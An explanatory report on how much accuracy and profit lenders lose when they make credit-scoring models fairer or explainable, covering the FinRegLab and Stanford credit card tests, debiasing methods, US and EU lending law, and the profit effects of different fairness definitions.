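# The measured costs of making models fair and explainable

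## Fairness and explainability rules, and how their cost is measured

Banks, card issuers and online lenders use statistical models to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. Retailers use similar models to target discounts, and transplant systems use them to rank patients. Laws and regulators often require the people who run these models to check whether the models disadvantage women or an ethnic minority, and to give reasons for a refusal. Complying can mean using a less accurate model or spending more to build one. Economists, computer scientists and some lenders have tried to measure the lost accuracy and added expense. Most of their evidence comes from consumer credit in the United States, where anti-discrimination law has covered lenders for about fifty years. The lending figures are also relevant to developers of AI systems, who now face a similar question about what safety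 measures cost them.

### From a predicted default to a decision

A credit model estimates an applicant's probability of default from what the lender knows, such as past late payments and current debts. The lender picks a cut-off and approves applicants whose probability is below it. Suppose a loan earns $100 if the borrower repays and loses $900 if the borrower defaults. With a default probability of p, the expected profit is 100(1 − p) − 900p, which is positive when p is below 10%, so the break-even cut-off is 10%. In general, the break-even cut-off is the gain from a repaid loan divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a default. Real lending is more complicated. For instance, lenders may charge riskier borrowers more instead of refusing them.

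The traditional way to get p is logistic regression. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results into a score:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

A logistic regression model turns its score, z, into a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of −3 gives about 5%. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), human developers select a fairly small number of inputs for such models and can use the weights to judge how much each input matters. Unless a developer adds a special term, one more late payment adds the same amount to every borrower's score.

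Gradient boosting instead builds a model out of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. The algorithm starts with one guess for everybody, such as the average default rate. It measures how far off that guess is for each past borrower, fits a small tree to those errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction. It then repeats the process on the remaining errors, often for hundreds of rounds. XGBoost is a common version. Because each question in a tree depends on the answers before it, the model can pick up combinations that a plain logistic regression misses. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, gives the hypothetical case of late mortgage payments that signal much more risk on a $200,000 balance than on a $50,000 one. But a model with several hundred trees is too large for anyone to follow by eye.

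Researchers usually compare such models by AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a lender can compute it before choosing a cut-off, but it doesn't account for how much money each mistake loses.

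Lenders also use measures other than AUC. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test their models for discrimination. Some lenders used AUC and some used plain accuracy. Others used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS), which is the widest gap between the cumulative score distributions of defaulters and repayers, and a few directly forecast dollars lost.

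### Equal approvals and equal errors

A fairness constraint limits a stated gap between groups. The simplest one is equal approval rates:

P(approve | group A) = P(approve | group B)

Lenders seldom insist on exact equality and instead compute the adverse impact ratio (AIR), the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group. If a bank approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, its AIR is 0.75. Unlike AUC, the ratio changes with the cut-off. A lender that approves nearly everyone will have an AIR close to 1 whatever model it uses, so a reported AIR means little without the overall approval rate.

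Equal error rates is a different constraint, and it looks at the lender's mistakes. A lender can refuse someone who would have repaid, or approve someone who goes on to default. The constraint requires both mistakes to be equally common in the two groups:

P(refuse | would repay, group A) = P(refuse | would repay, group B)

P(approve | would default, group A) = P(approve | would default, group B)

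Some researchers impose only the equality for people who would repay, a weaker requirement known as equal opportunity.

Equal approval rates and equal error rates generally conflict when the groups default at different rates. Say a lender approves 80% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default, in both groups alike. If 10% of group A would default, the lender approves 75% of that group (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%). If 30% of group B would default, it approves 65%. The error rates are the same for both groups, but the AIR is only 0.87 (65% / 75%). Raising it to 1 would mean treating equally good borrowers differently depending on their group. A study's figure for "the cost of fairness" is therefore based on one of these definitions and may not hold for the other.

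Lenders also lean towards approval rates because calculating them requires no repayment data. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that this makes accuracy hard to measure once a model is in use. Approval rates do need to be split by group, but US lenders are wary of collecting race from their customers, so many estimate it from surname and address. Practice varies, and one lawyer whom Black and colleagues interviewed described a bank that compares the model's predictions for Black and white borrowers with the groups' past default rates. The bank treats the model as low risk if it doesn't widen the historical gap, although such a model could still have a very poor AIR.

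### Simple models and explanations after the fact

A lender that has to explain a model can keep it simple from the start, or build a complex one and explain it afterwards. FinRegLab found that lenders use both approaches, sometimes together.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how the inputs produce the output. Examples include a logistic regression with a dozen inputs and a short table of points. A lender can also restrict a gradient boosting model, for instance with a monotonicity constraint. Such a constraint can ensure that predicted risk cannot fall as the number of missed payments rises. This makes the model's behaviour more predictable, but the model still has too many trees for a person to read.

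A post hoc explanation describes a complex model's behaviour in simplified form without changing the model. One common method, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases similar to a single applicant's. Another, SHAP, leaves out inputs in many combinations and uses the resulting changes in the prediction to assign each input a share of it.

Such explanations can be wrong about the model they describe. Inputs in a credit file overlap heavily, so an explanation that cites 60-day late payments may reflect a cluster of related delinquencies. FinRegLab also found that some tools were much worse than others at identifying the inputs that mattered, especially for complex models. Explaining a model afterwards avoids the loss of accuracy that restricting it may cause, but it takes computing time and risks giving applicants reasons that had little to do with the refusal.

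### What the law requires of lenders

US law forbids two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a rule that appears neutral harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if the lender did not intend it.

A disparate impact claim has three steps, which Laufer and colleagues illustrate with an applicant who was refused a loan. The applicant first shows a gap, for example that the lender approves women less often than men. The lender can then reply that its model serves a legitimate business need because it predicts default reasonably well. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model that meets the same need with a smaller gap. Such claims are possible under the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages.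 Courts have also consistently allowed them under the broader Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed them from its own rules under that act in 2026.

At that last step, the accuracy lost to fairness becomes a legal question. If the alternative has to predict default equally well, someone must decide how much lost accuracy still counts as equal. FinRegLab found no threshold for this in regulators' guidance as of 2023. The lenders in the 2026 interviews mostly settled it case by case, with the business side making the final decision. An applicant would struggle to challenge that decision, since building a rival model takes data and computing power that few individuals have. For that reason, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the law should require lenders to make a reasonable search for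 alternatives before using a model.

The explanation requirement comes from a separate part of the law, under which a lender that refuses credit must disclose the principal reasons. FinRegLab reports that regulators' guidance discourages listing more than four or five. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Many lenders group related inputs under general headings and give the headings as reasons. Four reasons can cover a good part of a decision based on a few dozen inputs, but much less of one based on several hundred. If the refusal depended on a combination, such as late payments together with a large mortgage, a list of separate factors may miss it.

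Banks must also deal with model risk management, the checks meant to keep them from relying on a faulty model. Reviewers ask whether the relationships in the model make sense and whether it holds up when economic conditions change. Both questions are easier to answer when reviewers can read the model. The pressure to use readable models weakened in April 2026, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. The new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the agencies expect it to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover online lenders without a bank charter, so they may have less reason than a large bank to prefer a simple model.

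The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk. Draft guidelines of May 2026 confirm that this includes consumer and mortgage scoring but excludes models used only for pricing, according to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* by the law firm William Fry. The obligations for these systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. The regulation also allows lenders, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where they need it to detect and correct bias.

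### The price of a constraint

The price of a constraint is what a firm loses when it replaces the model it would otherwise use, the baseline model, with one that satisfies the constraint. For any measure M where higher is better:

price = M(baseline model) − M(constrained model)

M can be AUC, accuracy or profit. For computing use, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed. Authors often divide the result to get a percentage, and the choice of divisor matters a great deal. Suppose a fairness constraint lowers AUC from 0.80 to 0.79.

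| What the fall of 0.01 is compared with | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline's AUC | 0.01 / 0.80 | 1.25% |
| The baseline's advantage over guessing | 0.01 / (0.80 − 0.50) | 3.3% |
| The pairs that the baseline ranks wrongly | 0.01 / (1 − 0.80) | 5% |
| The gain over an older model with an AUC of 0.78 | 0.01 / (0.80 − 0.78) | 50% |

All four percentages are correct. The 1.25% is the least informative, because half of the scale from 0 to 1 is worse than guessing and no lender would use a model that scores there. Measuring the loss against the model's advantage over guessing is a better default. The 50% is useful to a lender that has just paid to switch from logistic regression to gradient boosting and wants to know how much of the improvement it will keep.

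Plain accuracy is even more misleading. If 5% of borrowers default, a lender that approves everyone is right 95% of the time. A model whose accuracy drops from 96% to 95.5% has therefore lost half of its improvement over approving everyone, though its accuracy fell by only about half a percent. None of these scales measures money, and the same fall in AUC can mean very different financial losses depending on the loans' size and margin.

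It is also unclear how large a fall in predictive performance must be to matter. One vendor told Black and colleagues that modellers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another described modellers with a baseline KS of 0.5 who would reject an alternative at 0.49. The same vendor pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it, and asked why the same loss is unacceptable when it would narrow a racial gap.

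A difference in the sixth decimal place between two models' AUCs is noise on any data set a lender is likely to have. On a test set of 10,000 borrowers with 500 defaults, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.012 by the usual approximation. Testing both models on the same borrowers gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but not one precise enough to detect a difference that small.

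### Why the baseline matters

The measured cost of a constraint is the difference in performance between a model without it and a model with it, so the result depends heavily on which unconstrained model is used as the baseline. Suppose a careful team builds a constrained model with an AUC of 0.79, while the lender's existing model, which nobody has tuned for years, scores 0.77. Compared with the existing model, the constraint appears to raise AUC by 0.02. If the team had built an unconstrained model with the same care, it would have scored 0.80, which means the constraint lowers AUC by 0.01. The apparent gain came from tuning, which the lender could have done without the constraint.

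The opposite mistake is to compare the constrained model with the best possible one. In theory, unlimited data would yield a single most accurate model, called the Bayes optimal model. Black and colleagues (2024) note that the models firms use in areas such as hiring and credit can fall far short of it. If the best possible AUC here were 0.84, the constraint would seem to lower AUC by 0.05, but the lender's model would have been 0.04 below the best even without the constraint. A milder form of the error is to attribute the gap between logistic regression and a large neural network to an interpretability rule when the lender had no plans to use a neural network.

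A fair comparison gives both models the same data and the same effort, and tests them on borrowers whose records were not used to train either one. Laufer and colleagues show why the last condition matters with a hypothetical rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and every applicant in a newer set. The rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap between groups on the new data. By these measures it beats any real model, but it would be useless for deciding on the next applicant. Ordinary models can overfit in the same way, though less obviously.

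### Many models, equally accurate

Even compared with a good baseline, a fairer model is not necessarily less accurate. A prediction problem usually has many models that are about equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Fairness would have to reduce accuracy only if each problem had one best model, so that any departure from it made predictions worse.

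Equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Black and colleagues illustrate this with ten people and a model that gets one of them wrong. The error could fall on any of the ten, so there are ten such models, all 90% accurate. With more people, where the errors fall can affect whole groups. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes on 50 men and 50 women, and half of each group would repay. If it wrongly approves ten men and wrongly refuses ten women, it approves 70% of the men and 30% of the women, for an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.43. If it makes five mistakes of each kind in each group, it approves half of both and the AIR is 1. Accuracy is 80% in both cases. The 2024 article concludes that a model with a disparate impact almost always has a less discriminatory alternative that performs just as well, and that a developer who isn't looking for it is unlikely to find it.

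A lender can't always close the gap without losing accuracy. If 30 of the 50 men in the example would repay but only 20 of the 50 women, approving equal numbers requires at least ten mistakes, so no model with equal approval rates can be more than 90% accurate. A lender whose baseline model is 80% accurate could still, in principle, close the gap without losing accuracy, but one whose baseline is 95% accurate could not. Laufer and colleagues work out these bounds in general and find that a model with a smaller gap exists in most reasonable settings.

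Even when a model with smaller gaps exists, a lender may not be able to find it, because the lender does not know in advance who will default and can't choose where its errors fall. The same paper proves that the search is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, but argues that this is unlikely to be a serious obstacle in practice. Its experiments generated alternative models at random on real data sets, and some had smaller gaps on new data with no loss in performance.

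Most lenders search less thoroughly than that. The usual method in the 2026 interviews was to remove one input at a time and retrain the model. Only a few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1 or 2% of the best. Many lenders also keep demographic data from the people who build the models, for fear of committing disparate treatment, so the builders may not know what to fix.

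The measured accuracy loss from a constraint depends on how thoroughly researchers searched for models that satisfy it. If a better search finds a model with the same fairness gap and higher accuracy, the measured loss falls, though the constraint hasn't changed. If the baseline is sound, a published figure is best read as an upper limit on the accuracy loss that the constraint makes unavoidable.

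## Credit card models tested by FinRegLab and Stanford

Most lenders look for a fairer model by removing inputs one at a time. FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford's business school tested this approach against several others on the same US credit card data. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) found that removing inputs reduced accuracy and did little to improve fairness. Automated methods did better, raising the adverse impact ratio (AIR) by about 0.10 while lowering AUC by about 0.025.

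### The data and the starting models

One of the three national credit bureaus supplied the records. The researchers took a random sample of more than 600,000 people who applied for a new credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, and used about half to train models and half to test them. A borrower counted as a defaulter if, within two years, they fell severely behind on any card, had a card debt written off or went bankrupt. Outcomes are missing for about 38% of the sample, mainly because lenders refused those people a card, so the AUC figures describe only people who got one.

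The researchers inferred race from names and addresses. They combined Black and Hispanic applicants into one minority group and compared it with non-Hispanic white applicants. In the test data, 22% of the minority group and 13% of the white group defaulted.

The team built four models: a logistic regression, an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees, and two neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of adjustable calculations. The logistic regression and the smaller neural network each used 44 inputs that an automatic procedure had picked from 652. The other two models used all 652. Seven companies that sell tools for explaining or debiasing models also took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Four of them contributed a total of six models of their own.

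| Starting model | Inputs | AUC | AIR | Standardised gap in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Six company models | 20 to 1,306 | 0.844 to 0.871 | 0.68 to 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.58 |

For the AIR, the researchers set a separate cut-off for each model so that the people it approved had an average predicted default rate of 5%. The last column is the difference between the two groups' average predicted risk, divided by the standard deviation of all the predictions. It doesn't depend on a cut-off, and 0 would mean no gap.

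The more complex models were more accurate than the simple ones and their gaps were no larger, but all the gaps were large. Firms often treat an AIR of 0.8 as the minimum, and some use 0.9 internally. Blattner and colleagues expect lenders' own models to do better, because nobody had reviewed the test models for discrimination.

The large neural network's AIR was 0.08 higher than XGBoost's, and its AUC was only 0.011 lower. Some of the improvement in AIR may come from approving more applicants rather than from ranking them differently. The two models had nearly the same standardised gap, but the network's cut-off was 25%, compared with 20% for XGBoost. The network's predicted probabilities also matched the outcomes less well. If it underestimates risk, a cut-off based on its own predictions will approve more applicants, which by itself raises the AIR.

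### How the debiasing methods work

Five of the companies proposed fairer versions of the models, and the researchers added a method built from open-source software.

Two companies recommended dropping inputs, using tools that ranked each input by how much it contributed to the gap between groups. Most such tools in the study gave a high rank to inputs that strongly influenced the predictions and were correlated with race. The researchers then removed the inputs each company named and retrained the model.

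Another company kept all the inputs and changed how much each past applicant counted in training. In the standard form of this method, called reweighting, an applicant's weight is:

w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Suppose 20% of past applicants belong to a minority group, and 20% of that group defaulted, compared with 10% of everyone else. The overall default rate is then 12%. A minority applicant who defaulted gets a weight of 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, and one who repaid gets 0.88 / 0.80 = 1.1. A majority applicant who defaulted gets 1.2, and one who repaid gets about 0.98. In the weighted data both groups default at 12%, so a model trained on it is less likely to penalise traits that are more common in the minority group.

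The researchers' own method, joint optimisation, changes the goal of training. An ordinary algorithm looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. Under joint optimisation it minimises a sum:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The gap here is a version of the standardised gap in the table. Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary model, while a higher λ allows more prediction error to get a smaller gap. A lender can retrain at several values of λ and choose the model with the balance of error and gap it prefers.

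Adversarial debiasing trains a second model, the adversary, to predict each applicant's group from the credit model's output. Training penalises the credit model when the adversary predicts well, and continues until the scores reveal little about an applicant's group. One company combined this technique with joint optimisation.

The remaining company used an automated search that ignored race. Its software retrained the model with many combinations of inputs and training settings and kept a set of candidates. A separate compliance team could then measure the gap for each and choose one.

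Joint optimisation and adversarial debiasing use race during training, but the finished model doesn't need it to score an applicant. FinRegLab reports that worries about disparate treatment slowed lenders' adoption of both methods. By 2023 lenders seemed more comfortable letting their compliance teams use them.

### What each method cost

Starting from an XGBoost model, the three automated methods (joint optimisation, its combination with an adversary, and the search over inputs and settings) all raised the AIR by roughly 0.10 and lowered the AUC by roughly 0.025. The best of the resulting models had an AIR of about 0.8 and an AUC of about 0.85. None of the three methods was best for every model and every measure of fairness. With more than 34,000 defaults in the test data, the standard error of the AUC was about 0.001, so the drop in AUC is too large to be due to chance.

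The axes on FinRegLab's published chart of the XGBoost results run from about 0.855 to 0.870 for AUC and from 0.72 to 0.80 for AIR. A loss of 0.025 in AUC would put a model just below the chart's AUC range. The round figures therefore seem to describe the fairest models available, and a lender could choose a smaller gain in fairness to lose less AUC.

The 0.025 loss in AUC is about 7% of the XGBoost model's advantage over guessing and about half of its lead over the logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.820 and a worse AIR. A lender that switched from the logistic regression to a debiased XGBoost model would improve on both measures, but a lender already using XGBoost would lose the full 0.025.

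Dropping inputs did much worse. One company's proposal narrowed the gap but greatly reduced AUC, and the other company's reduced AUC without narrowing the gap. Reweighting changed almost nothing. On the logistic regression, dropping inputs sometimes improved accuracy, but the researchers had let the selection procedure pick replacements from the full set of 652 inputs, so the model also gained new ones.

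The companies' own models showed a similar pattern. Two automated searches based on adversarial methods produced good alternatives, some with a better combination of AIR and AUC than the researchers had reached with XGBoost. Three searches that dropped inputs reduced accuracy without reliably improving fairness. One of the three raised the AIR substantially at a 20% cut-off but didn't improve the standardised gap, which doesn't depend on the cut-off.

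Some of the automated results show a similar problem in their approval rates. The table gives the fairest XGBoost alternative from each of the three automated methods when a lender approves everyone whose predicted default risk is below 20%. The AIRs are calculated from the approval rates that Blattner and colleagues report.

| Model | Minority applicants approved | White applicants approved | Implied AIR |
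|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56% | 78% | 0.72 |
| Alternative A | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Alternative B | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Alternative C | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

Alternative C has the highest AIR, but it also approves far more people. With about a fifth of the test applicants in the minority group, overall approvals rise from about 74% to 84%. A looser cut-off alone would have raised the AIR. The starting models reached an AIR of 0.8 at cut-offs between 30% and 40%, where many more of the approved borrowers would default. Alternative B is better evidence that debiasing works, because it approves more minority applicants while approving the same share of white applicants.

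The fairer models also refused fewer minority applicants who would have repaid, but approved more who would default. The sizes of these changes are hard to trust because, for one method, the white paper reports that wrongful refusals of white applicants fell by 24 percentage points from a starting level of 10%, which is impossible.

### Why dropping inputs failed

Inputs in a credit file overlap. Suppose a score is the average of ten noisy measures of financial strain, and each measure is one unit higher, on average, in group B than in group A. The average score is then also one unit higher in group B. If the lender drops one measure, this gap stays the same because the other nine still differ by one unit. But the predictions get worse because an average of nine noisy measures is less precise than an average of ten.

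The researchers' tests of the ranking tools fit this explanation. In one test, they resampled the data so that both groups had the same distribution of an input that a tool had flagged, such as past bankruptcies. This evened out many other inputs too, because people with similar bankruptcy records also tend to be similar in related ways. The gap shrank a lot when a good tool had flagged the input. In another test, they changed the flagged inputs without changing related ones, and the gap shrank less.

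A good tool can therefore identify inputs linked to the gap without giving the lender a useful list of inputs to delete. Automated methods can adjust the influence of hundreds of inputs at once, relying more on those that predict default almost as well but differ less between groups. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) also credit these methods with considering fairness from the start of model building.

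### A different mix of applicants

The researchers built a second data set to test whether a model that looked fair on one set of applicants would also look fair on another. It included more applicants from areas where many Black and Hispanic households live, which raised the minority share from 20% to 28%. Default rates also rose, to 34% for the minority group and 19% for the white group.

The researchers first applied the existing models to these applicants without retraining them. Accuracy and fairness generally both got worse, but the debiased models were still clearly fairer than the models they were derived from.

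The companies then repeated their searches using a sample of the new data. With race data, the automated methods again raised the AIR by about 0.10, this time lowering AUC by about 0.03. Without race data for the new applicants, the methods had to predict race themselves, and the same improvement in fairness lowered AUC by a further 0.01 to 0.02. A lender that keeps demographic data from the people searching for a fairer model may therefore lose more AUC for the same improvement, although fewer companies attempted the search without race data.

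Searching again on the new data brought little benefit over reusing the models from the first search. The differences were under 0.01 in AUC and under 0.05 in AIR. Lenders may therefore not need a new search whenever their mix of applicants changes.

### A cheaper result from a European lender

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, a July 2026 preprint, reports a much smaller loss of predictive performance. It uses 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. Reweighting a logistic regression raised the ratio of a disadvantaged group's approval rate to that of other applicants from 0.67 to 0.85, and lowered AUC from 0.734 to 0.723.

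That is a gain of 0.18 in the ratio for a loss of 0.011 in AUC, about four times as much fairness per unit of AUC lost as in the FinRegLab tests. Reweighting barely worked in those tests, and Blattner and colleagues suspected this was because the company supplied only four distinct weights. But the standard method always produces four weights when there are two groups and two outcomes, so the number of weights can't easily explain why reweighting succeeded in Europe but not in the FinRegLab tests.

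The preprint's figures also have problems. It reports that the logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group 5.7 percentage points less often than the other group, or 0.67 times as often, which implies approval rates of only about 12% and 17%. If about 85% of applicants would repay, a model that refuses more than 80% of them can classify at most about a third correctly, but the preprint reports an accuracy of 78.5%. The approval rates and the accuracy can both be right only if they came from different cut-offs. The preprint also lists a coefficient for group membership in the logistic regression, but states that the model did not use group membership as an input. If this baseline did use it, removing it might account for some of the improvement.

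The preprint's other main result depends on the choice of baseline. A gradient boosting model with adversarial debiasing had an AUC of 0.765 and a ratio of 0.84, both better than the plain logistic regression. But the preprint's unconstrained complex models had AUCs above 0.78, so debiasing lowered AUC by at least 0.015 compared with the models a lender seeking accuracy would have used.

### Can fairness be free?

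Black and colleagues say that equally accurate but fairer models almost always exist. If lenders could reliably find them, fairness would cost lenders little beyond the search. Richard Pace, a fair-lending consultant, has challenged the case for debiased credit models in "Fool's Gold".

The mathematical limit that Laufer and colleagues describe is only a small obstacle in the FinRegLab data. A lender that could predict every default perfectly would approve 78% of minority applicants and 87% of white applicants. To equalise the two rates with the fewest mistakes, it would approve another 9% of the minority group, all of whom would default. Minority applicants make up about 20% of the total, so those mistakes would affect 1.8% of all applicants, and accuracy could still be as high as 98.2%. Real credit models are far less accurate than that, so fairer models with no loss of accuracy could exist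 in theory.

The starting models suggest that lenders won't find a fairer model by luck. Different teams built complex models with different inputs and methods, and nearly all of the models had about the same AUC and an AIR of 0.72 or 0.73. If these models disagreed about individual applicants, the disagreements mostly didn't change the gap between the groups.

When the companies and researchers searched for fairer models, they found some, but the largest gains in fairness came with a loss of accuracy. It is less clear whether lenders can make smaller gains without a significant loss of performance, which Blattner and colleagues list as a question for further research. They tested only a few methods, spent less time on the models than a lender would, and had to hide the names of some inputs from the companies at the bureau's request. A more thorough search might find a fairer model that loses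 less accuracy, or it might improve the starting model just as much.

The results also partly support the critics' doubts. Part of the rise in AIR came from approving more people, and the fairer models approved more minority borrowers who would default. A default costs the lender money and damages the borrower's credit record, so approval does not benefit every additional borrower.

The tests suggest that lenders lose much less accuracy when they narrow the gap with automated methods than when they drop inputs. Raising the AIR by 0.10 from a strong baseline still appears to lower AUC by about 0.025 to 0.03. The preprint reports a smaller loss, but its estimate is too uncertain to show that lenders can make a gain of that size without losing accuracy.

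## What fairness constraints cost lenders in profit

AUC measures how well a model ranks borrowers, but lenders also want to know how much profit they lose when the ranking gets worse. Published estimates differ widely. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, estimate that a lender would lose about 0.6% of its profit by giving creditworthy people in poorer and richer neighbourhoods the same chance of a loan. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, found that removing a gap in error rates between younger and older applicants reduced profit by more than 35%. The two studies closed different gaps and calculated profit differently.

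### The most profitable cut-off

A lender breaks even on a loan when the default risk is r / (r + c), where r is the gain from a repaid loan and c is the loss from a default. A lender earns the most that its model allows by approving everyone below that cut-off and nobody above it, because a loan adds to expected profit only if its risk is below the cut-off.

Meursault and colleagues assume that one default cancels the earnings from four repaid loans. On that assumption, a loan loses money on average when the applicant's chance of default is above 1/5, so the cut-off is 20%. The ratio varies by product. They report that a typical prime credit card lender may need as many as six good accounts to cover one default, which puts the cut-off at 14%. A subprime lender, which charges more, may need about three, which puts it at 25%.

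### Why the first extra loans cost little

A hypothetical lender with the 20% cut-off makes 700 loans with an average default risk of 8%. Each loan earns an average of 0.92 − 0.08 × 4 = 0.6 units, for a total profit of 420 units. The lender approves 450 of 600 majority applicants (75%) and 250 of 500 minority applicants (50%), so its adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.67.

To raise the adverse impact ratio (AIR), the lender starts approving minority applicants above the 20% cut-off for default risk. Assume there are 20 of them for every percentage point of risk. Approving those with a risk of up to 25% adds 100 loans with an average risk of 22.5%. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 4, each of these loans loses 0.125 units on average (0.775 − 0.225 × 4). The total loss is 12.5 units, or 3% of profit.

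| Highest risk approved in the minority group | Extra loans | Average risk of the extra loans | Profit lost | Share of the 420 units | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | – | 0 | 0% | 0.67 |
| 21% | 20 | 20.5% | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.72 |
| 22.5% | 50 | 21.25% | 3.1 | 0.7% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 100 | 22.5% | 12.5 | 3.0% | 0.93 |
| 26.25% | 125 | 23.1% | 19.5 | 4.7% | 1.00 |

Raising the AIR from 0.67 to 0.80 costs 0.7% of profit, and raising it from 0.80 to 0.93 costs another 2.2%, though each step adds 50 loans. The lender almost breaks even on a borrower just past the cut-off but loses a quarter of a unit on one at 25%. Going twice as far past the cut-off doubles both the number of extra loans and the average loss per loan, so the total loss is four times as large.

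The first extra loans cost this little only if the lender started at the most profitable cut-off and its risk estimates are accurate. If it had been refusing everyone with a risk above 15%, the first extra loans would have raised its profit. If its model underestimates the risk of people just above the cut-off, even the first extra loans lose a significant amount.

### How the definition of fairness changes the cost

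The definition of fairness determines how far past the cut-off a lender has to go. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) compared several definitions using about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. The study counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account, and set the break-even risk at 18%. Profit was highest when the lender set the best cut-off for each of four racial groups separately, without any fairness constraint.

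| Rule | Share of the highest profit | Loss compared with one cut-off for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% | – |
| Equal approval of people who would repay | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| Equal error rates of both kinds | 80.2% | 19.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% | 29.7% |

Ignoring race cost the lender less than 1% of its profit. Equal approval rates cost about 30%, because the groups' scores were so far apart that the lender had to approve applicants well below the break-even score in some groups and refuse profitable ones in others. Equal error rates also reduce profit, because a credit score predicts default better for some groups than for others. A lender can equalise both kinds of error only by making its decisions for every group as inaccurate as those for the group whose defaults the score predicts worst.

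A loan that costs the lender money may still help the borrower. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, simulated lending to two racial groups with the same credit scores. They assumed that a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. Under these assumptions, a loan raises the borrower's expected score as long as the default risk is below one third. If one default wipes out the profit from four repaid loans, loans with a default risk between 20% and 33% lose the lender money on average but raise the borrower's expected score.

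In the simulation with that ratio, requiring equal approval rates led to so much risky lending that it lowered a group's average score, while equalising approval rates only among people who would repay did not. When one default cancelled the profit from ten good loans, the lender was stricter from the start, and none of the rules lowered a group's average score.

Newer definitions of fairness may cost lenders less profit. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) looks at gaps in effort rather than in approvals or errors, and reports reducing the effort gaps by over 80% with only a modest fall in profit. But the unconstrained model's accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points over five runs, so a small fall in profit would be hard to measure precisely.

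### Eight methods on seven data sets

Kozodoi and colleagues used seven data sets to compare methods of making lending models fairer. The data sets had between 1,000 and 307,511 loan applicants, with default rates from 4% to 33%. In each, they compared applicants under 25 with older ones. They measured fairness by the error gap, which averages two differences between the groups: how often the lender approves people who would default, and how often it refuses people who would repay.

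They tested eight methods. Some alter the training data, some alter the training process, and others adjust the finished model's scores or decisions. The table gives the average change compared with an unconstrained model.

| Method | What it alters | Profit | Error gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Training data | −23% | −61% | −3.2% |
| Disparate impact remover | Training data | −11% | −5% | +0.8% |
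| Prejudice remover | Training | −4% | −9% | +0.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | −14% | −3% | −0.2% |
| Meta fair algorithm | Training | −7% | +21% | −3.0% |
| Reject option classification | Decisions | −31% | −75% | −8.6% |
| Equalized odds processor | Decisions | −60% | +11% | −16.2% |
| Platt scaling | Scores | −27% | +108% | −0.5% |

Only reweighting and reject option classification narrowed the gap by more than a tenth. Reject option classification changes the model's least certain decisions, approving the young applicants and refusing the older ones. The prejudice remover, which adds a penalty for unfairness during training, cost the least profit, partly because the researchers chose the size of the penalty to maximise profit. For the same reason, it didn't narrow the gap much. Three methods widened the gap. One of them, Platt scaling, is designed to make a given score mean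 the same default risk in both groups, not to narrow the gap.

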